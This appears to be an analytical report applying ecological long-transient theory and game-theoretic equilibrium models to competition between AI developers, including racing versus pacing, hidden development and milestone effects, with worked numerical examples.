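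The three versions hardly differ over ten rounds. When started from the behaviour observed in the first two rounds, all three give an average demand after ten rounds of about 5.5 in Israel and 5.0 in Slovenia. In the Israeli simulations, the most common demand typically moved from five to six by about round four, while in the Slovenian ones it typically stayed at five for more than 1,000 rounds. These results match the experiments fairly well, as do the simulations of the other two games.

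The ultimatum game settles slowly because the two sides learn at different speeds. A proposer whose high demand is rejected gets much less than a moderate demand would have earned, and soon stops making high demands. A responder who rejects a high demand gives up very little, so they have little reason to change. Once high demands become rare, responders have even fewer chances to learn to accept them.

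Roth and Erev give two reasons to prefer intermediate predictions when they conflict with long-run ones. First, real environments rarely stay the same for long enough for the long-run predictions to apply. None of the annual labour markets that Roth had studied went more than 50 rounds without a substantial change. Second, when learning has become very slow, small influences that the model leaves out can outweigh the effect of learning, so a model is more trustworthy while behaviour is changing quickly for reasons it includes.

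Roth and Erev's evidence comes from three games whose strategies they simplified, and they describe some of their broader conclusions as speculative. Equilibrium predictions did well in two of the three games, so the evidence doesn't show that such predictions are generally bad. Roth and Erev expect predictions to be reliable when the learning model and the equilibrium agree.

Their forecasts also needed data on how people behaved at the start. For AI firms, comparable data would include how much each lab spends on safety testing, how often it changes its release rules, and whether it changes them after a rival cuts corners. With a few years of such records, researchers could estimate $\beta$ and the rate of random switching instead of assuming them, and check whether labs imitate one another's safety practices.

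## What makes a transient long: crawl-bys, ghosts and slow manifolds

The 100 firms in Han and colleagues' race stay safe for about 2,200 years on average, then become unsafe in about 29 months. Ecologists see the same pattern in lakes, forests and fisheries, where a long period of apparent stability ends in a quick change. Hastings and colleagues require a long transient to look stable and to last much longer than the change that ends it. Morozov, Abbott and colleagues (2020), in *Long transients in ecology*, also count systems that drift very slowly the whole time, as Sytsma's "stable gap" scenario does. They add the condition that some parameter can make the transient arbitrarily long, which gives each mechanism its own formula for duration.

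Hastings and colleagues sort long transients into five types. The table gives an ecological case for each.

| Mechanism | Why the system lingers | Ecological case | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawl-by | It passes close to a saddle | Flour beetles in a laboratory | About 70 weeks (15 generations) |
| Ghost | A stable rest point has just disappeared | Clear water in shallow Dutch lakes | 1 to 5 years |
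| Slow manifold | Some variables change much more slowly than others | Model of spruce budworm in fir forests | About 50 years (over 50 budworm generations) |
| Noise | Random disturbances keep it from settling | Dungeness crabs on the US west coast | 45 years (10 to 15 generations) |
| High dimension | Many species, places or time delays interact | Microbes in a laboratory | 6 to 12 weeks (20 to 40 generations) |

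The last type matters less for AI race models, which usually have only a few variables, although a model with long delays in building factories could behave this way.

In all of these cases, a system can change abruptly without any recent change in its surroundings, so an analyst who looks for a triggering event may not find one.

These ecologists don't discuss AI, so the AI examples below are illustrations with invented numbers, unless they come from a named AI model.

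### Passing close to a saddle

Laboratory populations of flour beetles typically ended up oscillating, but many first stayed at a roughly constant size for a long time. The experiments began with similar numbers of beetles, yet only some showed this delay. A model that describes these populations quite accurately has a saddle, and Morozov and colleagues think the delayed populations probably started close to it.

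The length of a crawl-by follows from the unstable eigenvalue $u$. Near the saddle, a displacement $y$ along the unstable direction grows at rate $u$, so if it starts at $d$, then

$$y(t) = d\,e^{ut}$$

Let $L$ be the distance at which an observer would notice that the system is leaving. Setting $y = L$ gives the time this takes:

$$t = \frac{1}{u}\ln\frac{L}{d}$$

*Characterizing long transients in consumer-resource systems with group defense* (Arroyo-Esquivel, Hastings and Baskett, 2022) derives the same kind of formula for a population and its grazers. The model uses discrete time steps, so the logarithm of the growth factor per step replaces $u$.

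Suppose two AI developers are nearly level and a small lead grows at 0.76 a year, slightly faster than the 0.70 in Sytsma's "development flywheel" scenario. The lead then takes $\ln(20)/0.76$, or about 3.9 years, to grow from about 5 percent (a gap of 0.05) to 2.7-fold (a gap of 1).

Halving the initial gap adds only 0.9 years, but halving the growth rate doubles the time to 7.9 years. Knowing how fast leads grow is therefore more useful than knowing exactly how close the developers are today. In Sytsma's flywheel scenario with binding hardware, where $u$ is only about 0.15, the same growth would take about 20 years.

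This can also happen when the developers start far from parity. Suppose one leads by 0.55 in quality but trails by 0.45 in deployment. Each gap alone shrinks at a rate of 0.2 a year, and each feeds the other at a rate of 0.96, which gives eigenvalues of +0.76 and −1.16.

| Gap | Start | 18 months | 3 years | 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 1.05 |
| Deployment | −0.45 | 0.07 | 0.47 | 1.04 |

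The quality gap is smallest after about 17 months, so measurements at an 18-month milestone would show the developers near parity just as they were starting to diverge.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) models an AI capability race between cyberattackers and defenders rather than between AI developers. Both sides use AI agents and invest in making them more capable. Defenders can permanently remove a vulnerability, or they can try to detect attacks, which they must keep getting better at as attackers improve. This model also has a saddle, at capability levels of 0.60 and 1.61, with eigenvalues of ±0.173. A line through the saddle separates races that end in containment from those that end in runaway growth.

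Near the saddle, two races that start 0.01 from this line, on opposite sides, would both take about 23 units of model time to get 0.5 away from it. An observer could have trouble telling them apart for much of that time, although only one is heading for containment. Nagaraj and Lee describe their parameters as illustrative, so the 23 units don't correspond to any number of years.

Crawl-bys can also repeat. In some predator-prey models, the populations cycle forever but slow down each time they pass a saddle. When three species each outcompete one of the others, as in rock-paper-scissors, each period of dominance lasts longer than the one before. In Bashir and colleagues' model, AI developers also cycle between mostly safe and mostly unsafe behaviour. If such a cycle passed close to a saddle, a long spell of safety could end and later return without any change in policy.

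### After a rest point disappears

When water levels fell in about 70 shallow lakes in the Netherlands, plants spread and the water became clear. Once the levels rose again, clear water was no longer a stable state. Some lakes turned cloudy immediately, but others stayed clear for more than four years, a delay that Hastings and colleagues attribute to a ghost.

The simplest equation with a ghost is

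$$\frac{dx}{dt} = e + x^2$$

where $e$ is how far conditions are past the threshold (and not the base of natural logarithms). If $e$ is negative, the system has a stable rest point at $-\sqrt{|e|}$ and an unstable one at $+\sqrt{|e|}$. The two merge when $e$ reaches zero. If $e$ is positive, no rest point remains, but $x$ still moves slowly near zero because its speed there is only $e$. The time it takes to pass through is

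$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\frac{dx}{e+x^2} = \frac{\pi}{\sqrt{e}}$$

With time in months, this is 16 months for $e = 0.04$, 31 for $e = 0.01$ and 63 for $e = 0.0025$. The infinite limits hardly matter when $e$ is small, because $x$ moves very fast when far from zero. For $e = 0.01$, $x$ spends 25 of the 31 months between −0.3 and 0.3.

An agreement to hold back AI development could have a ghost, meaning that it could persist for a long time after it has stopped being an equilibrium. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that choose between racing and pausing. Racing is the only stable outcome if the expected loss from a catastrophe is small enough compared with the payoff from the race, and this is most common when the states are nearly level. We can use a threshold like this to predict where an agreement will end up, but not how long it will take to get there.

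Let $x$ be the developers' pace, where 1 is full speed and 0 is the pace at which the two rest points merge. Suppose that at first $e = -0.01$ and the agreement holds the pace at −0.1. Developers then come to see AI as less dangerous, which raises $e$ to 0.01. Nothing now sustains the agreement, but the pace rises only to 0.04 after a year and 0.16 after 18 months. It then reaches full speed in less than five more months.

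The developers are still complying at 18 months, even though the new equilibrium is a race. An analyst who looked only at the equilibrium would wrongly expect them to be racing by then, while someone who had watched them comply could wrongly conclude that the agreement was stable. The delay also depends on how far past the threshold the developers are. If $e$ had risen to 0.04, they would have reached full speed in about nine months.

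The ghost exists only if developers adjust gradually, for example because each responds to what the others did last quarter. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model would switch to their new equilibrium strategies immediately, so their agreement would have no ghost. The delay therefore comes from an assumption about behaviour, and an analyst would need evidence that real developers adjust gradually.

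Ghosts can mislead monitoring because a system can look normal after it has crossed the threshold. Morozov and colleagues give the example of a model of plankton and oxygen in the ocean. When oxygen production is slightly too low to sustain the plankton, the oxygen level stays within 10 percent of a constant value from about time 30 to time 300, then collapses.

More generally, a ghost lasts longer the closer the system is to the threshold, following a power law whose exponent depends on the model. A ghost can also resemble a cycle instead of a rest point. In one simulation by Arroyo-Esquivel and colleagues, the populations took over 5,000 steps to settle when a parameter was less than 1 percent past its threshold.

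A ghost prolongs a transient only if the system starts near it or passes by it. An agreement that had settled before conditions changed would already be near the ghost.

### Fast variables that follow slow ones

The spruce budworm is an insect that feeds on fir trees. Its numbers can change a lot over a few generations while the trees hardly change. But the condition of the foliage does change slowly, and after a long period with few budworms this leads to an outbreak.

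We can write such a system as

$$\frac{du}{dt} = f(u,v), \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = \varepsilon\,g(u,v)$$

where $u$ is now the fast variable, $v$ is the slow one and $\varepsilon$ is a small number. To analyse it, first hold $v$ fixed and solve $f(u,v)=0$. This gives the equilibrium of the fast variable, conditional on the slow one. Then let $v$ drift, and $u$ follows. These slow phases last for a time proportional to $1/\varepsilon$.

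Holding $v$ fixed is an approximation, because $v$ keeps changing. The mathematician Neil Fenichel showed when the error is small. If $u$ is strongly attracted to its conditional equilibrium, then for small enough $\varepsilon$ the full system has a slow manifold very close to these conditional equilibria. Paths that start nearby quickly move onto it and then drift along it. *Generalized Saddle-Node Ghosts and Their Composite Structures in Dynamical Systems* (Koch and Nandan, 2026) explains that researchers can therefore study the simpler case of $\varepsilon = 0$ and apply the results to the full system.

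Suppose that an AI leader's capability gap adjusts with a half-life of three months, while its hardware lead has a half-life of five years. After a breakthrough, the capability gap is 20 points, but the current hardware lead would sustain a gap of only 10. Eighteen months later, the gap has fallen to 8.7, close to the conditional equilibrium of 8.1 that the remaining hardware lead would sustain. This conditional equilibrium is therefore a good forecast for a milestone 18 months away, while the model's final equilibrium of zero is a very poor one.

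About 0.4 points of the remaining error arise because the capability gap always lags slightly behind the falling hardware lead, and less than 0.2 points are left from the breakthrough. If the capability gap had a half-life of two years instead, it would still be about 15 points at month 18, and the conditional equilibrium would be of little use.

Static models can therefore be useful even when the competition is changing. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race with public information, the leading team's safety depends on its current lead. If teams can change their precautions within weeks and the lead changes over years, an analyst can reasonably estimate how safety changes over time by putting each year's lead into the formula.

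The approximation fails if the variable assumed to be fast isn't. For example, Sytsma's fast-capital case treats capital as already settled. But with realistic depreciation, capital adjusts more slowly than the gaps do in the scaling-wall scenario, so the case treats the slower variable as the faster one.

Argasinski, Bedi and Broom (2026) give a similar warning in *Nullclines, Subnullclines and the Asymptotic and Transient Attractors in Eco-Evolutionary Dynamics*, using a model in which animals choose between fighting and avoiding fights. People commonly assume that population size adjusts faster than the mix of behaviours, but paths don't necessarily settle near the equilibrium population size for the current mix. They can instead run between a saddle and the stable rest point, some distance from either variable's conditional equilibrium.

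Even a correct conditional equilibrium can suggest the wrong eventual winner. Morozov and colleagues describe a model of two competing species in which one grows 500 times as fast as the other. The fast species nearly dies out at first, and anyone who watched only the first 20 units of time would expect it to disappear, but it eventually takes over completely. A conditional equilibrium is therefore a forecast for a limited period, and it should come with an estimate of when the slow variables will have changed enough to overturn it.

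### What noise does

Random disturbances can create a long transient in a system that would otherwise stay at rest. *Effects of stochasticity on the length and behaviour of ecological transients* (Hastings, Abbott and colleagues, 2021) simulates a population with two stable sizes. With weak noise, the population stays near whichever size it started at. With moderate noise, it stays near one for a long time and then jumps to the other. With very strong noise, it fluctuates too much to have distinct periods of stability. Han and colleagues' 100 firms resemble the moderate case because random changes of strategy eventually move them out of a safe state that would otherwise last.

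Noise can also keep a transient going. Dungeness crab populations at eight US ports would oscillate less and less if nothing disturbed them, but random disturbances keep setting off new oscillations.

Near a saddle, noise usually shortens the transient by pushing the system away. Without noise, two exactly level developers would stay level for ever. Suppose instead that random events shift the gap by about 3 percent a month in either direction, and that leads again grow at 0.76 a year. The shocks then typically have the same effect as an initial gap of about 0.06. The median time until one developer is 2.7 times as far along as the other is about 3.8 years, and each is equally likely to be the one ahead.

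Ghosts seem to be less sensitive to noise than saddles. *Ghost channels and ghost cycles guiding long transients in dynamical systems* (Koch, Nandan and colleagues, 2024) compares the two in simulations. As noise increased, the time spent near a saddle fell steadily, while the time spent near a ghost stayed about the same over a hundredfold range of noise and fell only when the noise was large. This may not hold for every ghost, since *Nonequilibrium Transient Centers in Continuous-Time Systems* (Pasion and Magpantay, 2026) cites research in which noise shortens transients near ghosts.

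Both results are about disturbances in random directions, but disturbances that all push the same way can hold a system near a ghost indefinitely. In the pacing illustration with $e = 0.01$, the pace takes about nine months to rise from −0.05 to 0.05. If a public scare about AI lowered the pace by 0.1 every nine months, the agreement would last as long as the scares continued.

Noise can also end an agreement early. While $e$ is still −0.01, the stable and unstable rest points are only 0.2 apart. A shock that raises the pace by more than that starts a race, even though the developers' incentives would otherwise have sustained the agreement. Hastings and colleagues describe the same effect in networks of plants and pollinators, which can collapse before conditions reach the threshold.

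### Telling a long transient from a rest point

One quantity can stay nearly constant while the rest of the system changes. Pasion and Magpantay give the example of an epidemic's "honeymoon period", when infections stay near zero but the number of people who could catch the disease keeps growing. The paused follower in Gan's model is an AI equivalent, since its computing power grows while the capability gap stays the same. An analyst with access to a model should therefore check that every variable has stopped changing, not just the one of interest.

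Pasion and Magpantay define a transient as a period in which the quantity of interest changes more slowly than a chosen speed for at least a chosen duration, and then exceeds that speed at some finite time. If a simulation stops during the slow period, you can't tell whether the model is in a transient or at a true rest point, so it's worth running the model well past the milestone even if nobody trusts its later results.

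If a model slows down and then speeds up again, the eigenvalues along its path help to identify the cause. Koch and Nandan's GhostID algorithm finds the slowest points on a path, checks that the path later leaves them, and checks whether an eigenvalue changes from negative to positive along the way, as happens in a ghost but not close to a saddle. In the equation $dx/dt = e + x^2$, the eigenvalue is $2x$, so it changes sign in the middle of the ghost.

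The algorithm found a known ghost in a coral reef model, and it correctly did not flag as ghosts the crawl-bys in a predator-prey model or the slow phases in a neuron model. It relies on a conjecture that Koch and Nandan haven't proved, and they note that other mechanisms might produce the same change of sign.

| Cause | What the model has there | Eigenvalues during the slow period | What makes it last longer |
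|---|---|---|---|
| True rest point | Every variable has stopped | All negative | It ends only if something disturbs it |
| Crawl-by | A saddle nearby | At least one positive, with no change of sign | A smaller $u$, or a start closer to the line that leads into the saddle |
| Ghost | No rest point, but a small change in conditions would create one | One changes from negative to positive | Conditions closer to the threshold |
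| Slow manifold | Fast variables in balance while slow ones drift | Fast ones strongly negative, slow ones near zero | A bigger difference in speed |
| Noise-driven switching | A rest point that would be stable without noise | All negative | Usually weaker noise |

The last column suggests a test that doesn't need eigenvalues. A modeller can change the starting state, the conditions, the speed of the slow variables and the noise one at a time, and see which one has the expected effect on the delay.

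It's much harder to identify a long transient from data alone. According to Hastings and colleagues, existing methods can miss an approaching change or raise false alarms. One warning sign is that a system recovers more slowly from disturbances as it approaches a threshold. In the pacing illustration, a small breach of the agreement has a half-life of 3.5 months when $e = -0.01$ and 6.9 months when $e = -0.0025$. Once $e$ is positive, the pace never comes back down by itself. How developers behave after a small breach may therefore be better evidence of an agreement's stability than a long period without one.

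## When equilibrium analysis is the right tool

AI developers look ahead, unlike flour beetles and budworms. Their decisions now depend partly on what they expect their rivals to do in two years, and this is the best argument for equilibrium analysis. Fudenberg and Koh give an example from January 2026, when someone asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so." Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement." Their answers depended on how rivals would behave later, and a model of firms that imitate one another leaves out that dependence.

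A strategic equilibrium of a dynamic game includes the players' expectations and the full path of play, so an analyst can use it to see what happens by month 18. The objection that a milestone will arrive before the game reaches equilibrium therefore does not apply.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for slower capability progress so that risk prevention could keep up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, published the same month, Fudenberg and Koh study when profit-maximising firms would slow down without a government making them.

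### Two cutoffs

In the model, each firm's capability $A_i$ rises at a speed of at most one, and the safety threshold rises at speed $g$. The hazard depends on $D$, the more capable firm's distance above the threshold. It may jump as soon as $D$ is positive, and it does not fall as $D$ grows. During a pause, existing capabilities keep generating risk until the safety threshold catches up with them.

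Until a disaster happens, firm $i$ earns profit at the rate

$$\pi_i = e^{\alpha A_i - \beta A_j}$$

where $\alpha$ is how much its own progress raises its profit, $\beta$ is how much its rival's progress lowers it, and $\alpha > \beta > 0$. Firms discount future profits at a rate $r$ greater than $\alpha-\beta$, since otherwise racing for ever without a disaster would be infinitely valuable.

Suppose the firms start level with each other and with the safety threshold. If both pace, profits grow at $g(\alpha-\beta)$ without risk. If both race, profits grow at $\alpha-\beta$ but the hazard builds up. Per unit of current profit, the two futures are worth

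$$P = \frac{1}{r-g(\alpha-\beta)} \qquad\qquad R = \frac{1}{r-(\alpha-\beta)+\lambda^{\text{eff}}}$$

The second equation defines the effective hazard $\lambda^{\text{eff}}$, the constant hazard that would give racing its actual value. Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if $\lambda^{\text{eff}}$ is at least the lower cutoff, $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$.

The upper cutoff applies to a firm that slows down while its rival always races. Slowing from full speed to $g$ reduces the firm's profit growth by $(1-g)\alpha$. It would regain $(1-g)\beta$ if its rival also slowed down, but because the rival keeps racing, slowing down is worthwhile only if the effective hazard exceeds the full $(1-g)\alpha$.

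| Effective hazard | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ | Racing only; permanent pacing from a level start on the threshold is impossible |
| From $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ to $(1-g)\alpha$ | Both racing and pacing |
| Above $(1-g)\alpha$ | Pacing, but not racing in every state |

Fudenberg and Koh study Markov perfect equilibria, in which each firm's speed depends only on the two capabilities and the safety threshold. They show that faster safety progress, higher risk and more patient firms all favour pacing. But even under the pacing strategy, the leader races if safety starts too far behind for waiting to be worthwhile.

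### The same slowdown with two different futures

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$, $r = 3$ and $g = 0.5$, and the hazard rises in proportion to $D$, at a rate that gives an effective hazard of 0.9. This lies between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1, so racing and pacing are both equilibria. The paper doesn't specify the unit of time. If it is ten years, firms discount at 30 percent a year, the effective hazard is 9 percent a year and the cutoffs are 5 and 10 percent a year. The figures in years below use this conversion. Those figures are new to this report, as are all calculations from this example that aren't credited to Fudenberg and Koh.

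One firm starts on the safety threshold with a lead of 0.1. If it slows down to the speed of safety progress, its rival catches up in 0.2 units of time, or two years. The firm's profit stays constant until then, because its own progress raises that profit exactly as fast as its rival's progress lowers it. After discounting, the profit from these two years totals 0.1504 times the firm's initial profit.

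The rest of its payoff depends on what happens after the rival catches up:

- If both firms then race, the future is worth 0.3448 at that point, or 0.1892 after discounting. The total is 0.3396, which is less than the 0.3448 the leader would get by racing immediately. It therefore races.
- If both firms then pace, the future is worth 0.4 at that point, or 0.2195 after discounting. The total is 0.3699, so the leader slows down.

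The leader does the same thing in both cases for the first two years, and so does its rival. An analyst who measured only the firms' behavior during those years couldn't tell whether slowing down was a mistake. This is a serious problem for studying the transient without a theory of what comes next.

The example also shows that the effective hazard is a poor guide to near-term risk, so even a reader who accepts the equilibrium may need to calculate the risk along its path. The hazard starts at zero and builds up, so two firms that race from the threshold have only a 3.5 percent chance of disaster by month 18, compared with 12.6 percent under a constant hazard of 9 percent a year. By year five the chance is 33 percent.

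### Threats and hidden development

A subgame perfect equilibrium also allows firms to respond to the history of play, as long as their strategies would still be an equilibrium after any history. This rules out empty threats. A simple example is a grim trigger, where both firms pace until either departs from pacing, and then both race forever.

The threat is credible if the hazard never exceeds $(1-g)\alpha$, because racing is then the best response to a rival that races. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, under this condition, firms can sustain permanent pacing if and only if pacing is worth at least as much as racing at every capability level they will later reach. With the profit function above, the comparison is the same at every level, so one check is enough. With other profit functions, permanent pacing is impossible if racing is better at even one later level.

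Letting firms base their actions on past play doesn't always make the outcome safer. If the hazard above the threshold is a constant $\lambda$ and $r+\lambda < \alpha$, some equilibria in the middle region give both firms higher profits than pacing does. Fudenberg and Koh construct one in which the firms take turns racing, accepting some risk of disaster in return for higher profits. Their model counts only the firms' profits, so an equilibrium that is better for both firms isn't necessarily better for everyone else.

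A threat also deters departures only if the rival can notice them. Suppose each firm sees its rival's models only when they are deployed, after a lag $L$. A firm that secretly races can build a lead of $(1-g)L$ before its rival responds. If the hazard always stays below $(1-g)\alpha$, firms can sustain pacing only up to some maximum lag $L^*$, at which the value of secretly racing equals the value of pacing.

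The next table gives $L^*$ for the example's values of $\alpha$, $\beta$, $r$ and $g$, but with a hazard that jumps to a constant level above the threshold. The effective hazard then equals that level.

| Hazard above the threshold, per year | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0 |
| 6% | 0.9 years |
| 7% | 2.0 years |
| 8% | 3.5 years |
| 9% | 6.1 years |
| 10% or more | Any lag |

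With these numbers, hiding models for three months would raise the hazard needed for pacing only slightly, from 5 to about 5.3 percent a year. But if profits, risk and discounting all worked ten times as fast, the limits would be a tenth as long, so a limit of 0.9 years would become about a month. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing an outside evaluator, such as METR, inside each company could shorten the lag, because the evaluator could report on models before deployment.

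### A bound on disaster by each date

When a game has many equilibria, an analyst can still look for something that holds in all of them. Fudenberg and Koh find an upper bound on the probability of disaster by any given date. Their argument starts from the payoff a firm can guarantee itself whatever its rival does. The firm can always race, but it may be able to guarantee itself more by pausing, because its rival also wants to avoid a disaster and so has a reason to wait for safety. Applying this argument repeatedly, from later dates back to earlier ones, raises the guaranteed payoff towards a limit.

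High risk also reduces how much the firms can earn between them. If they had run too much risk by date $t$, their average payoff would have to be below the guarantee, which can't happen in equilibrium. This gives a maximum cumulative hazard $\bar\Lambda(t)$, and so

$$\Pr(\text{disaster by } t) \le 1-e^{-\bar\Lambda(t)}$$

The result requires $r > \alpha$, safety progress at more than half of full speed, and firms that start level on the threshold.

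If racing is an equilibrium, a bound that covers every equilibrium can't be lower than the risk from racing, so such a bound is useful mainly above the upper cutoff. In the numerical example, the probability of disaster by year five is zero in one of the two equilibria discussed so far and 33 percent in the other. To narrow that range, we would need evidence about which equilibrium the firms are in rather than a better proof.

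### If a milestone ends the game

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the competition continues until a disaster happens, and the threat of future racing works only if the competition will continue. Suppose instead that both firms know when the game will end, and that nothing they have done affects them after that. In the numerical example, racing gives both firms higher expected profits than pacing if fewer than about 5.4 years are left. Racing increases profits immediately, while the risk takes time to build up, and most of it comes after the game has ended, when it no longer affects the firms.

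Among plans that switch once from pacing to racing, the best is to switch about 3.7 years before the end, if the end is further away than that. With a milestone 18 months away, the firms would race the whole time, even though the same parameters give a pacing equilibrium when there is no end date.

That assumes the firms get nothing after the milestone. The result changes if they expect to share something valuable afterward that a disaster would destroy. With 18 months left, pacing is better for both if that future is worth more to each firm than about 1.4 years of its current profits. Anyone who expects advanced AI to be extremely profitable would expect it to be worth more than that, so cooperation doesn't have to break down as the milestone approaches.

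How the firms divide the prize matters more. Suppose the firm that is ahead at the milestone takes everything, even if its lead is tiny, and level firms split the prize equally. A firm that starts racing slightly before its rival gets a lead that the rival can't close, because neither can go faster than full speed. It doubles its expected share but accepts a 3.5 percent risk of disaster. Pacing would then collapse immediately, and a grim trigger couldn't prevent it. So before using the pacing result, an analyst should ask whether a slight lead at the milestone brings a larger share of the prize.

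### Known and uncertain end dates

The classic argument that players won't cooperate if they know when the game will end uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Nobody has a reason to cooperate in the last round. Everyone knows this in the second-last round, so nobody can use future cooperation as a reward then either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

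If the end is uncertain, there is always a chance of another round. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 3 per round, mutual defection pays 1, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5. With a grim trigger and a probability $\delta$ of another round, cooperation is worthwhile if

$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \ge 5+\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$$

which means that $\delta$ must be at least 0.5. To apply this to a milestone, let one round be the time a firm takes to notice a defection and respond. If the milestone has the same chance of arriving each month, $\delta$ is at least 0.5 whenever that response time is no longer than the median wait. If defecting against a cooperator paid 9 instead of 5, $\delta$ would have to be 0.75. With the AI Futures Project's median waits of 9 to 22 months for TED-AI, firms would then have to respond within about 4 to 9 months.

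The chance of arrival may also rise as the milestone gets closer. Bernheim and Dasgupta (1995), in *Repeated Games with Asymptotically Finite Horizons*, study games in which the probability of continuing falls towards zero. For an important class of these games, they find that whether any equilibrium can improve on the one-shot outcome depends on how that probability falls. So cooperation doesn't necessarily fail as the end becomes more likely.

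The unravelling argument is also fragile, because it requires everyone to know the end date, to know that everyone else knows it, and so on. *Cooperation in Repeated Games* (Neyman 1999) shows that an exponentially small departure from this common knowledge is enough to allow cooperation. According to *Private Information about the Game Horizon* (Salmi 2024), players can cooperate even when each privately knows a deadline and the deadlines are strongly correlated. AI companies are closer to this case than to the textbook one, because each has its own forecast of the milestone and only a rough idea of its rivals' forecasts.

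However, these results show only that cooperation is possible. In *Finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments without a commonly known end* (2012), one player receives the true number of rounds as a signal and the other receives a number five rounds too low. Immediate defection and cooperation until the second-to-last round are then both equilibrium outcomes.

Experiments suggest that fast responses matter more than backward induction. In *A Continuous Dilemma*, pairs of people played a prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds and could change their choices at any time. The median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90 percent in most cases. It was less than half that when the game had eight separate periods instead, and close to zero in one-shot games.

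*Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time* (Bigoni, Casari and colleagues) found that people cooperated more easily when they knew the end date than when it was random. With experience, they learned to defect later, whereas unravelling implies that they would defect earlier. In games with separate rounds and a random end, *Cooperation under the shadow of the future* (Dal Bó) found that cooperation rose with the probability of another round.

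It's hard to say how far these findings apply to companies that take months to respond and could lose everything from one mistake. But they make it risky to assume that a known milestone date would destroy cooperation. Milchtaich and Weiss (2002), in *Acquired Cooperation in Finite-Horizon Games*, also show that players may cooperate despite a known last round if cooperating makes defection less and less attractive. Joint monitoring of data centres might have this effect if it made secret racing harder each year.

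### If payoffs or speeds change at the milestone

Most milestones wouldn't end the competition, but they could change $\alpha$, $\beta$ or the speeds of capability and safety research. The right condition here is therefore Fudenberg and Koh's, which requires pacing to beat racing at every later capability level. Today's parameters alone can't show whether that condition holds.

Take the constant hazard of 9 percent a year, for which the cutoffs are 5 and 10 percent. If full speed is $v$ instead of 1, the lower cutoff becomes $(v-g)(\alpha-\beta)$. Now suppose that AI starts to automate research:

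- **Capability research doubles in speed and safety research doesn't change.** The lower cutoff rises to 15 percent a year, and only racing is an equilibrium.
- **Both double in speed.** The lower cutoff rises to 10 percent, so pacing still fails. Each year of pacing now costs twice as much profit growth, while the hazard it avoids is the same.
- **Only safety research speeds up, from 50 to 60 percent of full speed.** The cutoffs fall to 4 and 8 percent, so pacing is an equilibrium and racing isn't.

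If the change comes on a fixed date and firms see each other's moves immediately, they could still pace until then in all three cases. So the original solution might describe the next 18 months correctly, even if it is completely wrong about what comes afterwards. The solution would be less reliable if a certain capability level triggered the change, because racing would then also bring the change forward.

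### If firms don't know which equilibrium they are in

An equilibrium assumes that each firm correctly predicts what the others will do. This is a strong assumption when racing and pacing are both equilibria. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a race game in which two companies choose between safe and unsafe development. If a company that is always unsafe has between a 51.5 and 92.1 percent chance of losing everything, the game has one equilibrium in which both companies are always safe and another in which both are always unsafe.

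The game's payoffs determine how likely a company must think it is that its rival is safe for being safe to be the better choice. If the risk is 60 percent, the company must think the chance is at least 68 percent. This threshold falls to 40 percent when the risk is 70 percent, and to 3 percent when the risk is 90 percent. Two companies with the same payoffs but different beliefs can make opposite choices, and the resulting combination isn't an equilibrium.

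Fudenberg and Koh's other 2026 paper, *Racing to Ruin*, models this kind of doubt explicitly. Firms advance at a fixed speed until they stop for good, and each fears that its rival might be a "crazy" type that never stops. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both equilibria. With high trust, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever in any equilibrium.

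In the paper's numerical example, if a unit of time is a year and firms take two years on average to discover that a rival has stopped, moderate trust begins when each firm thinks the other has about a 9 percent chance of being rational. High trust begins at about 17 percent. These thresholds are low partly because the example's hazard rate is extremely high, at 1 a year.

Faster detection doesn't always help firms avoid a race. If the chance that a rival is rational is about 8 percent, stopping together is an equilibrium when detection takes longer than about 2.3 years. With faster detection, each firm would rather wait and check that the other has stopped, so stopping together is no longer an equilibrium. The firms can avoid the race again only if detection takes less than about seven months, because one can then risk stopping first.

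The same paper also has a result that doesn't depend on which equilibrium the firms choose. If firms observe each other perfectly and both know that they are rational, the leader never stops earlier than a monopolist would. It never goes beyond the point at which a firm would stop if it believed its rival's technology was frozen. In one example, where AI lowers firms' production costs, these limits are 0.511 and 0.588, so the leader's final capability is almost the same in every equilibrium. Multiple equilibria are a problem only if they differ in the output the analyst needs.

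*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed principles for AI legislation and described steps Anthropic had already taken voluntarily. If both racing and pacing are equilibria, voluntary steps like these could matter mostly because they affect what rivals expect. A purely static comparison of benefits and drawbacks would miss that effect.

### Turnpikes

Economists also study rest points even when the horizon is finite, because for many problems the best path goes quickly to a rest point, stays close to it for most of the time and leaves it near the end. Paul Samuelson and his co-authors compared the rest point to a turnpike, or motorway, which is worth a detour on a long journey but may not be on a short one.

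Trélat and Zuazua (2025), in *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond*, prove a typical result for problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. If the horizon $T$ is long enough, the distance from the rest point at time $t$ is at most a constant times

$$e^{-\nu t}+e^{-\nu(T-t)}$$

where $\nu$ is a rate that depends on the problem. The first term is the displacement left over from the start, and the second comes from preparing for the end.

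If $\nu$ corresponds to a half-life of six months, the sum of the two terms is 0.002 halfway through a ten-year horizon, so the rest point is an excellent approximation. Halfway through an 18-month horizon, the sum is 0.71. With a half-life of five years, it would be 1.8 at that same point, and the formula would be practically useless for predicting the next 18 months.

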